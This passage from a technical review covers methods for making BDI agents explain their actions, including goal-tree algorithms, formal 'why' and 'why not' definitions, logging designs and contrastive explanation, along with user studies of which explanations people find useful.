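The languages also didn't let an agent inspect its own decisions. The team considered two workarounds, and both had drawbacks. One was to add steps to the agent's program that record its actions as new beliefs, but an emergency can interrupt the agent between an action and its record. For example, the firefighter might put out the fire, notice the victim and rush off before recording that the fire is out. After saving the victim, it would go back to fight a fire that no longer existed. Recording each action in advance doesn't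 help, because an interruption would then leave the agent believing it had done something it hadn't.

The other way was to build a separate module for logging and explanation. This can't disrupt the agent's plans, but it requires double maintenance, as REX and VISTA did. Changing the interpreter to log each decision as it makes it would avoid this, but would mean modifying software that other people also use.

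The team settled on a compromise in 2APL, which lets a programmer group several steps into an atomic plan that the agent's other activities can't interrupt. The firefighter can then spray the fire and record the result without doing anything in between, but the programmer still has to write the recording step. The team considered all such solutions improvised and thought the makers of agent languages should build explanation into them.

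In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied earlier work on debugging agent programs to questions from robot users.

### Algorithms for choosing a reason

Even a short path through a goal tree contains several true reasons, and an explainer has to choose among them. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, define five simple algorithms, each of which picks one kind of item near the action. Applied to the firefighter's use of foam, they give these answers:

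| Algorithm | What it picks | Why did you use foam? |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 (parent goal) | The goal directly above the action | "I want to put out the fire" |
| G+2 | The goal two levels above the action | "I want to handle the incident" |
| B+1 (enabling belief) | The belief that allowed the action | "There is no water" |
| B+2 | The belief that allowed the parent goal | "There is a fire" |
| Gnext (next step) | The goal or action that comes afterwards | No answer, because nothing follows |

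The first four answers are the four parts of the full explanation. Gnext is useful for an action that prepares for another one. For example, if the firefighter is walking to the house with water, the answer would be "I want to put water on the fire."

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues built an agent around a single algorithm. The agent, written in the agent language GOAL, worked with a person to find and deliver coloured blocks in the right order. It explained each action by giving the action's goal, with messages like "I am going to Room C2 to deliver a light green block". One of its rules adopts the goal of delivering a block and, in the same step, stores the belief that the agent is now delivering that block. The researchers switched the explanations on and off through a separate set of communication rules, so they could compare the two versions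 without changing how the agent behaved.

The best algorithm may depend on how the action relates to its neighbours in the tree. Harbers and colleagues distinguish four relations between a goal and the items below it. With *all*, the agent must achieve every item, in any order; with *seq*, every item in a fixed order; with *one*, exactly one item; and with *if*, an item only when the agent holds certain beliefs. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested this idea in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* with an agent that made pancakes, comparing the parent goal, the enabling belief and the next step as explanations across three of these relations.

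Harbers and colleagues used this and two other small studies of people's preferences to write rules for explainers. By default, an explanation should combine the parent goal with the enabling belief, as in "I want to put out the fire and there is no water."

They add an exception for actions that can be done in any order when the goal above them is part of a fixed sequence. Suppose a cook can fetch flour, milk and eggs in any order but needs them all before mixing the batter. The explanation for fetching eggs should then also mention mixing the batter, since gathering the ingredients is not much of a reason by itself.

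Another exception applies when an agent chooses between alternatives. Suppose an agent wants to buy ingredients and can either cycle or drive to the shop. If it explains cycling by the parent goal, it says, "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop." It should instead use the goal above that and say that it wants to buy ingredients.

But this exception doesn't suit the firefighter. Foam and water are also alternatives, so the rule would replace "put out the fire" with "handle the incident", which the filter removes because everyone knows it. The rule works for the shop because the programmer inserted a goal, "go to the shop", that adds nothing to the action, whereas in the firefighter's tree the goal above the choice is the informative one. Broekens and colleagues address this more directly by advising programmers to put a meaningful goal above each choice, or else to include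 more items in the explanation.

### The same behaviour from two different trees

The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends partly on how the programmer structured the goal tree. The paper on the theoretical framework gives an example from salary negotiation training, in which a person plays the employer and an agent plays a job applicant. In the agent's first tree, the goals were stages of a negotiation. When the agent proposed a 40-hour week, it explained that it wanted to explore each side's wishes about working hours, because it wanted to explore all wishes.

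The researchers then rebuilt the tree around the applicant's personal goals without changing the agent's behavior. The agent now explained that it wanted to work no more than 40 hours a week so that it would have time to prepare for a trip, and that it accepted a good offer because it wanted to travel round the world in a year's time. These answers are better for this trainee, who is supposed to learn to ask about the interests behind a demand, but someone testing the negotiation software might prefer the old ones.

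Both sets of answers come from the tree that produced the behaviour, so anyone comparing them with the tree would find no error. But if the programmer had written "pay the mortgage" instead of "travel round the world" and changed nothing else, the agent would presumably have made the same proposals. A goal's position in the tree affects what the agent does, but its name, like canned text, may affect only the explanation.

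Harbers and colleagues also divide "Why did you do this?" into five questions: what the goal was, why the person had that goal, how the action achieved it, why the person acted at that time, and why they chose that action over another. In their example, a person phones a friend to wish him a happy birthday, because the friend appreciates such calls. Phoning achieves the goal because it lets the person talk to the friend. The person calls today because it is the friend's birthday, and phones instead of emailing because a call is more personal.

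An agent can answer some of these questions from its goal tree better than others. The parent goal gives the purpose of an action, and the goal above it may explain why the agent has that purpose. An enabling belief often explains the timing, and stored preferences can explain the choice between alternatives. But the tree doesn't usually contain why an action achieves its goal, because the agent can act without that information. A firefighter agent that goes to the truck for an explosion meter doesn't need information about what the meter measures, just as MYCIN didn't need information about what tetracycline does to teeth.

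Harbers and colleagues suggest adding such facts to the tree as conditions that the agent always believes. "Explosion meters measure the danger of an explosion" could be a condition for fetching one. Since the agent never stops believing it, the condition doesn't change its behaviour, but the explainer can now mention it. This is an easy way to add a justification, though it makes the explanation harder to check. If a tester deleted the belief and reran the decision, the agent would no longer fetch the meter. The belief would therefore pass a counterfactual test as a real cause, even though the programmer added it only so that the explainer could cite it.

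### When a plan is interrupted

The team admits that its algorithm has trouble when an agent changes its mind partway through a plan. Suppose the firefighter goes to the house to put out the fire, sees a victim there and starts saving the victim instead. If a trainee later asks why the firefighter went to the house, the algorithm replies that it went to put out the fire. That was its original reason, but the answer could suggest that the firefighter hadn't seen the victim. A better answer would add that the firefighter then switched to saving the victim, and that being at the house was useful for that too.

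A time-stamped log could solve part of this problem by showing when the goal changed. The explainer would also have to recognise that an action the agent took for one goal had helped with another. The tree contains a clue, since "go to the house" appears under both goals, but the team's algorithm looks for the reason behind a single action at the time the agent chose it. The trainee is asking about a longer stretch of behaviour, in which the agent continued the same action after its goal changed.

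How the programmer writes the interruption affects what information remains to explain it. 2APL has rules for revising plans, and one of the firefighter's amounts to "Whatever I am doing, if there is a victim, save the victim and then carry on." The rescue plan has to end by deleting the belief that there is a victim, or the rule would apply again and the firefighter would never get back to the fire. This rule preserves the unfinished steps but makes it easy to lose track of which plan an action belongs to.

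The programmer could instead make "put out the fire" a goal in its own right. Goals stay in a list that an explainer can read. But 2APL tries to pursue every goal on the list in each cycle, so the firefighter might try to fight the fire and carry the victim at once. To prevent this, the programmer has to make the agent drop the goal of putting out the fire when the rescue starts. The explainer then needs a log to determine that the firefighter ever had that goal.

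Explaining how an agent handles several goals is still a research problem. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, an outline of a doctoral project, Montese objects that existing methods often assume an agent has a single goal, or several that don't affect each other. The project aims to explain when, how and why an agent pursues several intentions and puts one before another.

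## Formal answers to "why" and "why not", 2017 to 2026

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) gave the name "explainable agency" to an ability that Debrief and the virtual firefighters shared, that of explaining their decisions and the reasoning that produced them. They thought people would not trust autonomous agents that lacked this ability, and pointed out that common machine-learning techniques give results that are hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn and its passenger wants to know why.

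The definition asks for the reasoning that produced the choice, so a merely plausible account of the turn would not qualify. Researchers have since used the term more loosely. Montese, for example, applies it to a method that infers a car's intentions from recordings of driving. The method uses how cars behaved in similar situations to estimate how likely the car is to achieve a possible goal, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and treats a high probability as an intention. It can give a sensible answer about any car, including one driven by a neural network, but it reconstructs that answer from observed behavior.

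BDI agents have a better chance of meeting the definition, because an explainer can read their goals, beliefs and plans. The remaining problem is to define which of these belong in an answer.

### Valuings and the coffee example

The firefighters explained their actions by goals and beliefs, but people also mention what they like. Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain behaviour, counts such "valuings" as a third kind of reason, separate from desires and beliefs. A valuing is a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome, such as enjoying snow. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) added valuings to goal trees and defined which items an explanation should contain.

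Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who needs coffee. The kitchen has a machine that makes bad coffee and requires a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has a good machine in her office. A shop a few buildings away sells the best coffee.

```
get coffee                  (choose one)
    from the kitchen        if a staff card is available    bad, free
        get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee
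    from Ann's office       if Ann is in                    good, free
        go to the office, get a pod, get coffee
    from the shop           if Jo has money                 very good, expensive
        go to the shop, pay, get coffee
```

The labels on the right describe each option's effect on things Jo cares about. Each option also has a distance from Jo. The programmer states how the agent ranks options by these labels, and the ranking can depend on the situation.

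The definition takes the form of a function. Its inputs are the action in question, the goal tree and the trace of what the agent did, and its output is a set of reasons. If the trace does not contain the action, the output is a special value meaning that the question makes no sense. Otherwise the function works down the tree:

- When it reaches the action in question, it adds the action's preconditions, because the agent could not have acted without them.
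- At a goal with several parts, it looks only inside parts that the agent had already worked on, because the others could not have influenced the action.
- At a choice, it also adds the condition that allowed the chosen option and the conditions that ruled out others. For every option that was still open, it adds that the agent preferred the chosen one.

The function also adds two kinds of reason from outside the choice itself. If a later action needs the result of this one, it adds that the agent did this action in order to do the later one. The second kind is the goals above the action, except those that are choices, because "I wanted to get coffee from the shop" already implies "I wanted to get coffee".

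Suppose all three options are open, Jo is near the shop, and coffee quality matters most. Jo goes to the shop, and someone asks why Jo paid there. The answer has four parts:

| Part of the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| I had money | The condition of the shop option |
| The shop has the best coffee, and quality matters most | The preference over the kitchen and the office |
| I needed to pay in order to get the coffee | The link between two steps |
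| I wanted to get coffee from the shop | The goal above the action |

If Ann had been out, the answer would also say she was out, and the comparison would cover only the kitchen. If Ann had left for a meeting while Jo was on the way to her office, the answer would add that Jo had tried to get coffee there and failed.

The definition also answers the question in the paper's title. If Ann is out and Jo has no money, Jo drinks the kitchen's coffee, and the reasons are those two facts and the availability of a staff card. The coffee's quality is not a reason, since Jo has no other option available to compare it with.

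A separate algorithm turns the reasons into English and can lose information. In one version of the example, quality and price are equally important and distance matters less. The algorithm generates a sentence explaining that the shop is preferable because of its quality and distance, but omits price, on which the shop is the worst of the three. In other cases the algorithm can include a drawback, for example that Jo chose the kitchen despite its poor coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

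A more serious concern is that whenever the agent passes over an open option, the function returns a preference for the option the agent took. This is correct if the agent chooses by its valuings. But many BDI interpreters take the first plan that fits, and for such an agent the function would return a preference that played no part in the decision.

The rule about goals also shares a drawback with Harbers and colleagues' exception for alternatives, because it would drop "put out the fire" from the explanation of using foam.

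### Recording how the agent decided

If an agent records its criteria when it applies them, it is easier to check whether a preference decided its choice. *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) proposes a way of writing agents that do this, called TriQPAN (Trigger, Query, Process, Action and Notify). An event triggers a process, which looks up the beliefs it needs, works out what to do, acts, and then notifies the rest of the agent. The notification includes a record of the trigger, the lookup results, the criteria and the chosen actions. One process's notification can trigger the next, so adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to selecting a plan, with a record of each step.

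The researchers built the pattern into SARL, an agent programming language, and stored the records in a database that keeps every event in order. Programmers who use SARL's goals and plans get the records with little or no extra work.

Their version of the coffee agent rates each plan by multiplying its scores for quality and cost, then multiplying by 1 if the plan is possible or 0 if it isn't. Bad coffee scores 0.3, good coffee 0.5 and very good coffee 1. Free coffee scores 1 and expensive coffee 0.5. With a staff card available and Ann out, the kitchen gets 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, the office gets 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the shop also gets 0. The agent lists these three ratings both when asked why it chose the kitchen and when asked why it did not choose the office.

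The details behind the ratings are more useful than the list. The kitchen's record includes a distance of 20, but the formula does not use distance, so an explanation that repeated the whole record might wrongly suggest that distance had mattered.

But even this record can leave a choice unexplained. If Ann had been in, the office would have scored 0.5. If Jo had also had money, the shop would have scored 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 too, assuming its formula has the same form as the other two. The recorded criterion, "highest applicability", does not distinguish between the two plans. Their order in a list would presumably have decided the choice, but the record does not mention that order.

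Rodriguez and colleagues require every process to depend only on its trigger and the results of its lookups. The same inputs therefore lead to the same actions, so anyone can rerun a recorded decision and compare the outcome with the record, which is a good safeguard against faulty logging.

It doesn't ensure that the wording of the criteria is accurate, though. In the second example, a search-and-rescue drone flies back to base when its battery is low and gives "Recharge on LOW Battery" as the reason. The programmer typed that phrase next to the code that sets the drone's destination, so it is canned text. If the phrase went out of date, a rerun would reproduce both the action and the wrong reason.

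The database can also answer questions about patterns over time, such as whether the agent always gets coffee within ten minutes of starting work, or never gets any after 3 p.m. None of the earlier systems offered this, and an inspector may care more about such patterns than about any single decision. A query can also run continuously, so a person watching the drone sees each change of destination with its reason.

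### A button for robot users

Several researchers and organisations had recommended that robots have a button marked "why did you do that?". Koeman and colleagues built a prototype by adapting programmers' tools. Ko and Myers's Whyline already let people ask why a Java program had or had not produced some output, and others had applied the idea to agent programs.

The prototype works with agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language whose formal semantics is a set of rules defining exactly how the agent's state changes at each step. Koeman and colleagues attached log entries to these rules. The log records when the agent creates or selects an intention, which plans it finds applicable, which one it picks, and when it changes a belief or acts. It stores changes instead of a full copy of the agent's memory each time, so logging doesn't slow the agent much and the state at any point can still be reconstructed.

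Each type of event then has a fixed form of answer. The agent acted because it had selected a plan containing that action. It selected the plan because an event had triggered the plan and the plan's condition held. It held a belief because it started with that belief, perceived it, or ran a plan that added it. An explainer can chain these answers back to a perception or to the start of the program, but it shows users only a short explanation by default. In one example, a user asks why a robot lifted some rubble, and can then click on part of the answer to ask why the robot believed it was at position (5, 5).

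Gwendolen agents switch between intentions, so the event just before an action may belong to an unrelated task. Koeman and colleagues gave every intention a number, and the explainer follows only events with the same number as the action. It then turns program terms into ordinary English using a list of translations written for each application.

They tried the prototype on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The program chooses a path based on the wind and an acceptable level of risk. Its developers said the explanations would be useful to their users, who are experts in flying and inspection, but no users tried them.

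The prototype can't answer "why not" questions, and its answers to "why" don't explain why an agent chose one applicable plan over another. When several plans are applicable, Gwendolen by default picks the one that comes first in the program. The rule for explaining the choice cites only the chosen plan's own condition, even though the log contains all the applicable plans. The researchers also tested the tracing with another language, on a small wheeled robot. In a log from that robot, two plans were applicable: one stopped the robot because someone had pressed its switch, and the other printed a message about an obstacle. The log records that the robot selected the plan numbered 1, but not the reason.

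### The beer robot at different levels

Yan and colleagues separate what to log from what to show. Their tool shows developers the reasoning cycles, perceptions, messages, belief changes, plans available for a goal, selected plan and progress of each intention. For designers, it merges these into fewer events. For example, "plan selected" and "intention created" become one event, "new intention".

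The causal links between events also depend on the level. In the designer's version, a goal explains an intention, which explains an action. A failed action explains a failed intention, which explains a failed goal.

In one example, a domestic robot brings its owner beer from the fridge, up to a daily limit set by a Department of Health. Once the owner reaches the limit, the robot sends a refusal message. If a designer asks why it sent the message, the tool answers that the robot had formed an intention to handle its failure to achieve the goal of bringing beer. Earlier in the log, the designer can find that the goal failed because no plan was applicable. Neither explanation mentions how much beer the owner had drunk, which is the actual reason, because the tool links actions to intentions and intentions to goals but leaves out beliefs.

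The message does give a reason, that the robot may not serve more than 10 beers a day, but this is canned text and doesn't quite match the code. The robot refuses only if it has already served more than 10 beers, so it serves the eleventh and refuses the twelfth.

Yan and colleagues also require that if one event explains another for designers, the developer's entries behind those events are linked in the same way. Their example links break this requirement. For designers, an intention explains an action, and the intention comes partly from a "plan selected" entry. For developers, only the creation of a goal can explain anything, so "plan selected" never appears in the explanation of an action. Yan and colleagues describe the developer's links as a simple example that others could improve.

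The developer's log is more useful than its links. The researchers planted a bug that stopped the robot from recording that new beer had arrived, so it ordered more. The ordinary program output showed a second delivery but not its cause. The tool's log showed that the robot had selected a plan that required the fridge to contain no beer, which points directly to the missing belief.

### Finding where two accounts differ

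A full explanation repeats much that the listener already knows. Harbers and colleagues guessed which parts to leave out. Louise Dennis and Nir Oren proposed a dialogue in which the person and the agent find the point on which they differ.

The agent and the person each start with a trace of the same period. The agent's trace records what happened, while the person's describes what should have happened, given the plans, priorities and perceptions the person thinks the agent had. The person opens the dialogue by asking why the agent did or did not do something at a certain time. The agent may reply by naming a plan. The person can accept this, ask why the agent chose that plan, object that the agent has no such plan, or claim that another plan takes priority. The agent explains a plan by citing the beliefs that met its condition, and a belief by citing the perception or earlier plan that produced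 it. The dialogue must end because the answers move back in time.

In one example, a rover is meant to drive to a waypoint and then on to a drilling site. It stops at the waypoint, and a person asks why it did not go on. Both agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the drilling site, but they disagree about whether the terrain was safe. The rover stopped because, from time 15 onwards, it no longer believed the terrain was safe.

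Another robot has plans for inspecting the walls and the barrels at a storage site. The person asks why it did not inspect the wall, believing that walls take priority over barrels. The robot's program gives the two plans equal priority, and its language chooses at random between such plans, so the robot had no reason to prefer the barrels. The dialogue should end at this disagreement over priority.

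Dennis and Oren prove that if the two traces contain different actions, some dialogue will reach a difference in plans, priorities or perceptions. The proof assumes that both sides reason without mistakes from what they believe. That assumption suits two programs better than a person and a program, and in their implementation software plays both parts. Many of the generated dialogues also covered points on which the sides already agreed. A later version of the rules lets each side ask only about things it disputes.

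Davies and Esfandiari (2026) point out in *Ex-Plan* that a user may still have to follow a long chain of "why" questions before reaching the decisive fact.

### Why this rather than that

Davies and Esfandiari shorten the search by having the user state the expected action at the start. Their system, Ex-Plan, answers contrastive questions of the form "why X rather than Y?", where the alternative Y is called the foil. In 2026, Michael Winikoff proposed a related method that works out the reasons for the actual action, as in the coffee example, and then deletes those that the foil shares.

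Ex-Plan takes the agent's plans and its log as inputs. The running example is again the beer robot, without the daily limit. Simplified, its plans for bringing beer are:

```
take beer    if no beer in hand, beer in fridge, at fridge
go to fridge if not at fridge
order beer   if at fridge, no beer in fridge
carry beer   if beer in hand, not at owner
deliver beer if beer in hand, at owner
```

In the test run, the robot believes there is a beer in the fridge. The owner asks for one, and the robot goes to fetch it. When the robot arrives, it stops believing that the fridge contains beer and orders five more. The owner asks why it ordered beer rather than taking one.

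Ex-Plan first finds the plan that led to the actual action by searching back through the log for the plan selection that belongs to the same intention. Here, that plan is "order beer".

It then searches for plans that contain the foil and finds only "take beer". If there had been several, Ex-Plan would have chosen the one whose conditions most resembled those of "order beer", on the assumption that the user had the most similar alternative in mind.

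The third step subtracts the actual plan's conditions from the foil plan's conditions. Both plans share the trigger, which is the goal of the owner having a beer, and the condition of being at the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari report that one condition remains, "beer in fridge". But by their own formula there are two:

```
{goal, no beer in hand, beer in fridge, at fridge}
  minus {goal, at fridge, no beer in fridge}
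  = {no beer in hand, beer in fridge}
```

The robot had no beer in its hand, so the extra condition was true and blocked nothing. The subtraction compares the text of the two plans and doesn't check which conditions held.

In the last step, Ex-Plan takes each remaining condition and looks for the most recent event, before the decision, that made the condition false. For "beer in fridge", this is the removal of the belief when the robot reached the fridge. For "no beer in hand", there is no such event because the robot had not picked up a beer, so the condition is left out of the answer. Ex-Plan therefore correctly explains that the robot ordered beer because it had just stopped believing there was any in the fridge.

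However, the step that removes the harmless condition can also remove the real reason. Suppose the robot starts with no belief about the fridge's contents and finds it empty. In this language, "no beer in fridge" holds whenever the robot lacks the belief that there is beer, so it orders some, as before. But "beer in fridge" was never true, so no event made it false, and Ex-Plan would find no reason to report. Debrief had similar trouble with absent facts. Checking each condition against the robot's beliefs when it made the decision would fix both of Ex-Plan's problems.

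The same plans also cover a case where the foil was possible. Suppose the robot found a beer in the fridge and carried it to the owner. "Deliver beer" is now applicable because the robot has the beer and is with the owner. "Go to fridge" is also applicable because its only condition is that the robot is not at the fridge. An interpreter that takes the first applicable plan would send the robot back to the fridge with the beer still in its hand.

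The owner would ask why the agent did that rather than deliver the beer. Ex-Plan would subtract the conditions and get "beer in hand" and "at owner". Both are true, and no event has made either false since, so Ex-Plan would again return nothing. The actual reason is that one plan comes before the other in the file. The fridge was empty in the test run, so this bug did not appear. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that, in general, explaining a choice between applicable plans requires the agent's software to record why it selected one, such as its position or priority.

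They also acknowledge that Ex-Plan can miss conditions that the agent calculates instead of storing. For example, Yan and colleagues' robot checks the owner's daily limit by counting the beers it has served, so the log doesn't record when this condition changes. The owner therefore could not get a proper answer to why the robot refused a twelfth beer rather than bringing it.

Ex-Plan produced the expected contrasts in all three of its test scenarios. In one, a car turned left instead of right, and the unmet condition for turning right was that the car had chosen the right-hand route. This tells the passenger only that the car was no longer planning to turn right. The useful reason is the earlier one, that there was heavy traffic on the right. Ex-Plan can find such earlier reasons only if the log links a change of belief to the plan that caused it.

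### Answers from semantics and answers from logs

The choice between two applicable plans is a good test of where each method's answer comes from. The table shows the answer each method would probably give if the agent had simply taken the first plan.

| Method | Source of the answer | Answer when the first of two applicable plans won |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff and colleagues | The semantics of goal trees, applied to a trace | A preference, which the agent may not have had |
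| Dennis and Oren | The language's semantics, applied to two traces | Which plan has priority, once the program's order is translated into priorities |
| Koeman and colleagues | A log, linked by rules taken from the semantics | The chosen plan's condition |
| Yan and colleagues | A log, linked by rules the researchers chose | The goal |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | A log that each decision writes about itself | The ratings and the recorded criterion |
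| Davies and Esfandiari | The text of the plans, checked against a log | Nothing |

Answers derived from formal semantics can cover options that the agent never tried, because the rules determine what would have made those options possible. They are wrong if the real interpreter chooses differently from the rules. Answers from logs avoid that problem, but they can't include a reason that nobody arranged to record. TriQPAN relies on logs the most. It needs no formal semantics, so it also works for programs that aren't BDI agents, such as the drone, but the programmer has to write the criteria for those programs by hand.

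## What user studies measured, 2009 to 2026

From 2009, researchers tested whether people find agents' reported reasons useful by showing them explanations from BDI agents, or sentences like those such agents produce. Most of these studies measured which explanations people liked, and few measured whether people could do anything better after reading them.

### How people explain what people do

Most of the studies follow Malle's account of everyday explanation. As Harbers and colleagues summarise it, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes but usually explain intentional behaviour by the person's reasons. If a firefighter breaks down a door, people might say she wanted to reach a victim or thought someone was inside. They can also describe the background to her reasons ("she trained for rescues") or what made the action possible ("she had an axe").

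A BDI agent stores goals and beliefs, so it can report reasons more easily than the other two. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, point out, following Malle, that people can often infer a goal from an action, because most people want similar things in similar situations. Beliefs are harder to infer. Anyone who sees a firefighter spray foam can guess that she wants to put the fire out, but not that she believes there is no water. If Malle is right, an agent should cite a belief when the listener can already guess its goal.

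People also mention emotions, which few BDI agents represent. In one experiment described in Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020), people watched films of a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation and explained the behaviour in their own words. They mentioned emotions only slightly less often for the robot than for the human.

### Instructors, novices and cooks

In the first study of the virtual firefighters, *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2009), eight instructors from the Dutch navy played a 20-minute training scenario about a fire on a ship. They then explained 12 of the virtual characters' actions as they would to a trainee. Of their 88 written explanations, 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two. The researchers classified every reason as a belief (52) or a goal (62). The instructors then chose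 the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action.

The instructors also suggested that when an action has important consequences for other characters, the explanation should include those characters' points of view. Goal trees can't easily do this, because a firefighter's tree contains only the firefighter's own goals.

In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer asked 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting to choose among four answers for each of 16 actions. In the same year, Broekens and colleagues tested the pancake-making agent on three groups of ten people who knew how to make pancakes. Each group rated only one kind of answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

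The table compares two kinds of answer, the parent goal and the enabling belief. The percentages show how often people picked each as the most useful, and the cooks' figures are average ratings.

| Relation of the action to its parent goal | Instructors: goal / belief | Novices: goal / belief | Cooks: goal / belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several steps, in any order | 33% / 13% | 25% / 50% | 3.2 / 2.5 |
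| One of several steps, in a fixed order | 51% / 28% | 43% / 34% | 2.9 / 2.8 |
| One of several alternatives | not tested | 8% / 85% | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| Done only under a certain condition | not tested | 2% / 97% | not tested |

The novices' choice of explanation clearly depended on the type of action. When the agent acts only under a certain condition, the useful information is that the condition held, and nearly all the novices chose that explanation. For steps that can be done in any order, the cooks rated the next step highest (3.4), and half of the instructors' choices were for the goal two levels above the step.

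The instructors and cooks mostly favoured explanations based on goals, while the novices mostly favoured those based on beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers find beliefs harder to work out for themselves, and that experts may not realise how easily a trainee can infer a goal. This fits Malle's account, but the three groups also saw different agents and answered in different ways, so experience may not be the cause.

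The cooks rated none of the single-reason answers highly. The best average ratings were 3.4, 3.0 and 2.9, close to the midpoint of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harbers and colleagues call these ratings above average, but they put the average at 2.5. When the cooks looked at the agent's goal tree and marked what they would use in an explanation, they picked 1.7 items on average, often a belief and a goal. Harbers and colleagues based their advice to combine the two partly on these choices, although nobody in the three studies had rated a combined answer.

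### Goals, beliefs or both

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared 19 children aged 8 to 11 who had type 1 diabetes with 19 parents at a diabetes camp. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy named Jimmy and offered two explanations for each, one based on a belief and one on a goal. For example, it said it had told Jimmy to take dextrose for low blood sugar either because he didn't yet know how to correct it or because the robot wanted to teach him how.

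Both groups usually chose the goal. Kaptein's thesis reports medians of six choices out of nine for the children and seven for the adults, a small but significant difference (p = 0.042). The parents and children knew a lot about diabetes, so their preference for goals matches that of the instructors and cooks.

Wang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in their study of the kitchen robot. Their 33 volunteers rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

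| Explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the decision | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a further, unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The high-level goal did barely better than a statement of what the robot was doing, probably because the volunteers already knew the goal. In the dishwasher scenario, the user has just given the order, so "I want to load the dishwasher" gives them no new information. They need to know that the robot can't open the door while it is holding cups. In the diabetes study, by contrast, the goal was the one directly above the action, and nobody had stated it beforehand.

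Kopecka and colleagues compared explanations that gave both a belief and a goal with explanations that gave only one of them. They created a goal tree for a household robot and described 28 of its actions to 468 people in the UK. Each person saw one explanation per action and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. For "The robot prepared a meal", the belief was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Seven of the 28 explanations combined a belief with a goal, and another seven only restated the action.

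The median score out of 49 was 42 for the combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements, and the difference between beliefs and goals was not significant. The combined answers scored highest, or tied for highest, with 64% of people. This is the strongest evidence for the combination that Harbers and colleagues had recommended, partly because the sample was large and the researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. But the combined answers also contained more information than the others, and the study could not show whether this particular pairing helped more than any second reason would have.

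### A bus ticket and a valuing

None of those studies included valuings. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant named SAM that knows they go home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. One day SAM buys a bus ticket without asking, and they press a button for an explanation. Participants, many of them students, rated five explanations and ranked them:

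| What the explanation contained | Rank |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and a valuing | First |
| Beliefs, a valuing, a goal and a link between two steps | Joint second |
| Only a valuing | Joint second |
| Only beliefs | Joint last |
| Beliefs and a goal | Joint last |

The beliefs were that no bicycle was available and that the user had money. The valuing was that the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. In the statistical model, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, while including beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and goals by 1.7. Including the link ("I needed to buy a ticket so that you could go by bus") cut the odds to about a third, but it appeared only in the longest explanation, so people may have been reacting to the length.

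The combination of beliefs and a goal, which did best in Kopecka and colleagues' study, tied for last here. This is because SAM's goal, to let the user catch the bus, is obvious from the ticket, and the beliefs explain only why the user couldn't cycle. Walking was still possible, and only the valuing explains why SAM passed it over. Winikoff and colleagues had included valuings in their definition for choices like this.

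Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single reason, as in much earlier work, are too short. Their results only partly support this. The best explanation gave more than one kind of reason, but giving the valuing alone worked better than giving the beliefs and goal together. The number of reasons seems to matter less than whether the explanation addresses the option the listener had in mind.

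### Explanations that lowered confidence

Answers to contrastive questions are supposed to be shorter than full explanations, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) first measured how much shorter they are. When an agent gets its own staff card for the kitchen coffee machine, the full explanation can have six parts. If the user asks why it didn't get a colleague's card instead, the answer has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and found that the contrastive answers stopped growing once the full ones passed about ten reasons.

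Winikoff then divided volunteers into three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After removing careless or inconsistent responses, Winikoff analysed those of 104 people. Each person read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, everyone, including those who had seen no explanations, compared the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios.

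| What Winikoff measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive in scenarios 1 and 2, full in 3 and 4, neither in 5 and 6 |
| Perceived quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Trust in the system | Higher with contrastive than with full explanations, for both systems |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher with contrastive than with full explanations, in scenario 2 only |
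| Confidence that the system did the right thing | Higher with contrastive than with full explanations in scenarios 1 and 2; higher with no explanation than with full explanations in 3 and 4 |

In scenarios 3 and 4, people preferred the full explanation, yet the group who received it was less confident in the system than the group who received no explanation. A study that measured only preference would have recommended the version that produced less confidence. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. Contrastive explanations had an advantage over full explanations but did not differ significantly from no explanation in any scenario.

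The contrastive answer in scenario 3 was also based on the wrong alternative. It explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. The answer would not have helped a reader who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, as Ex-Plan does.

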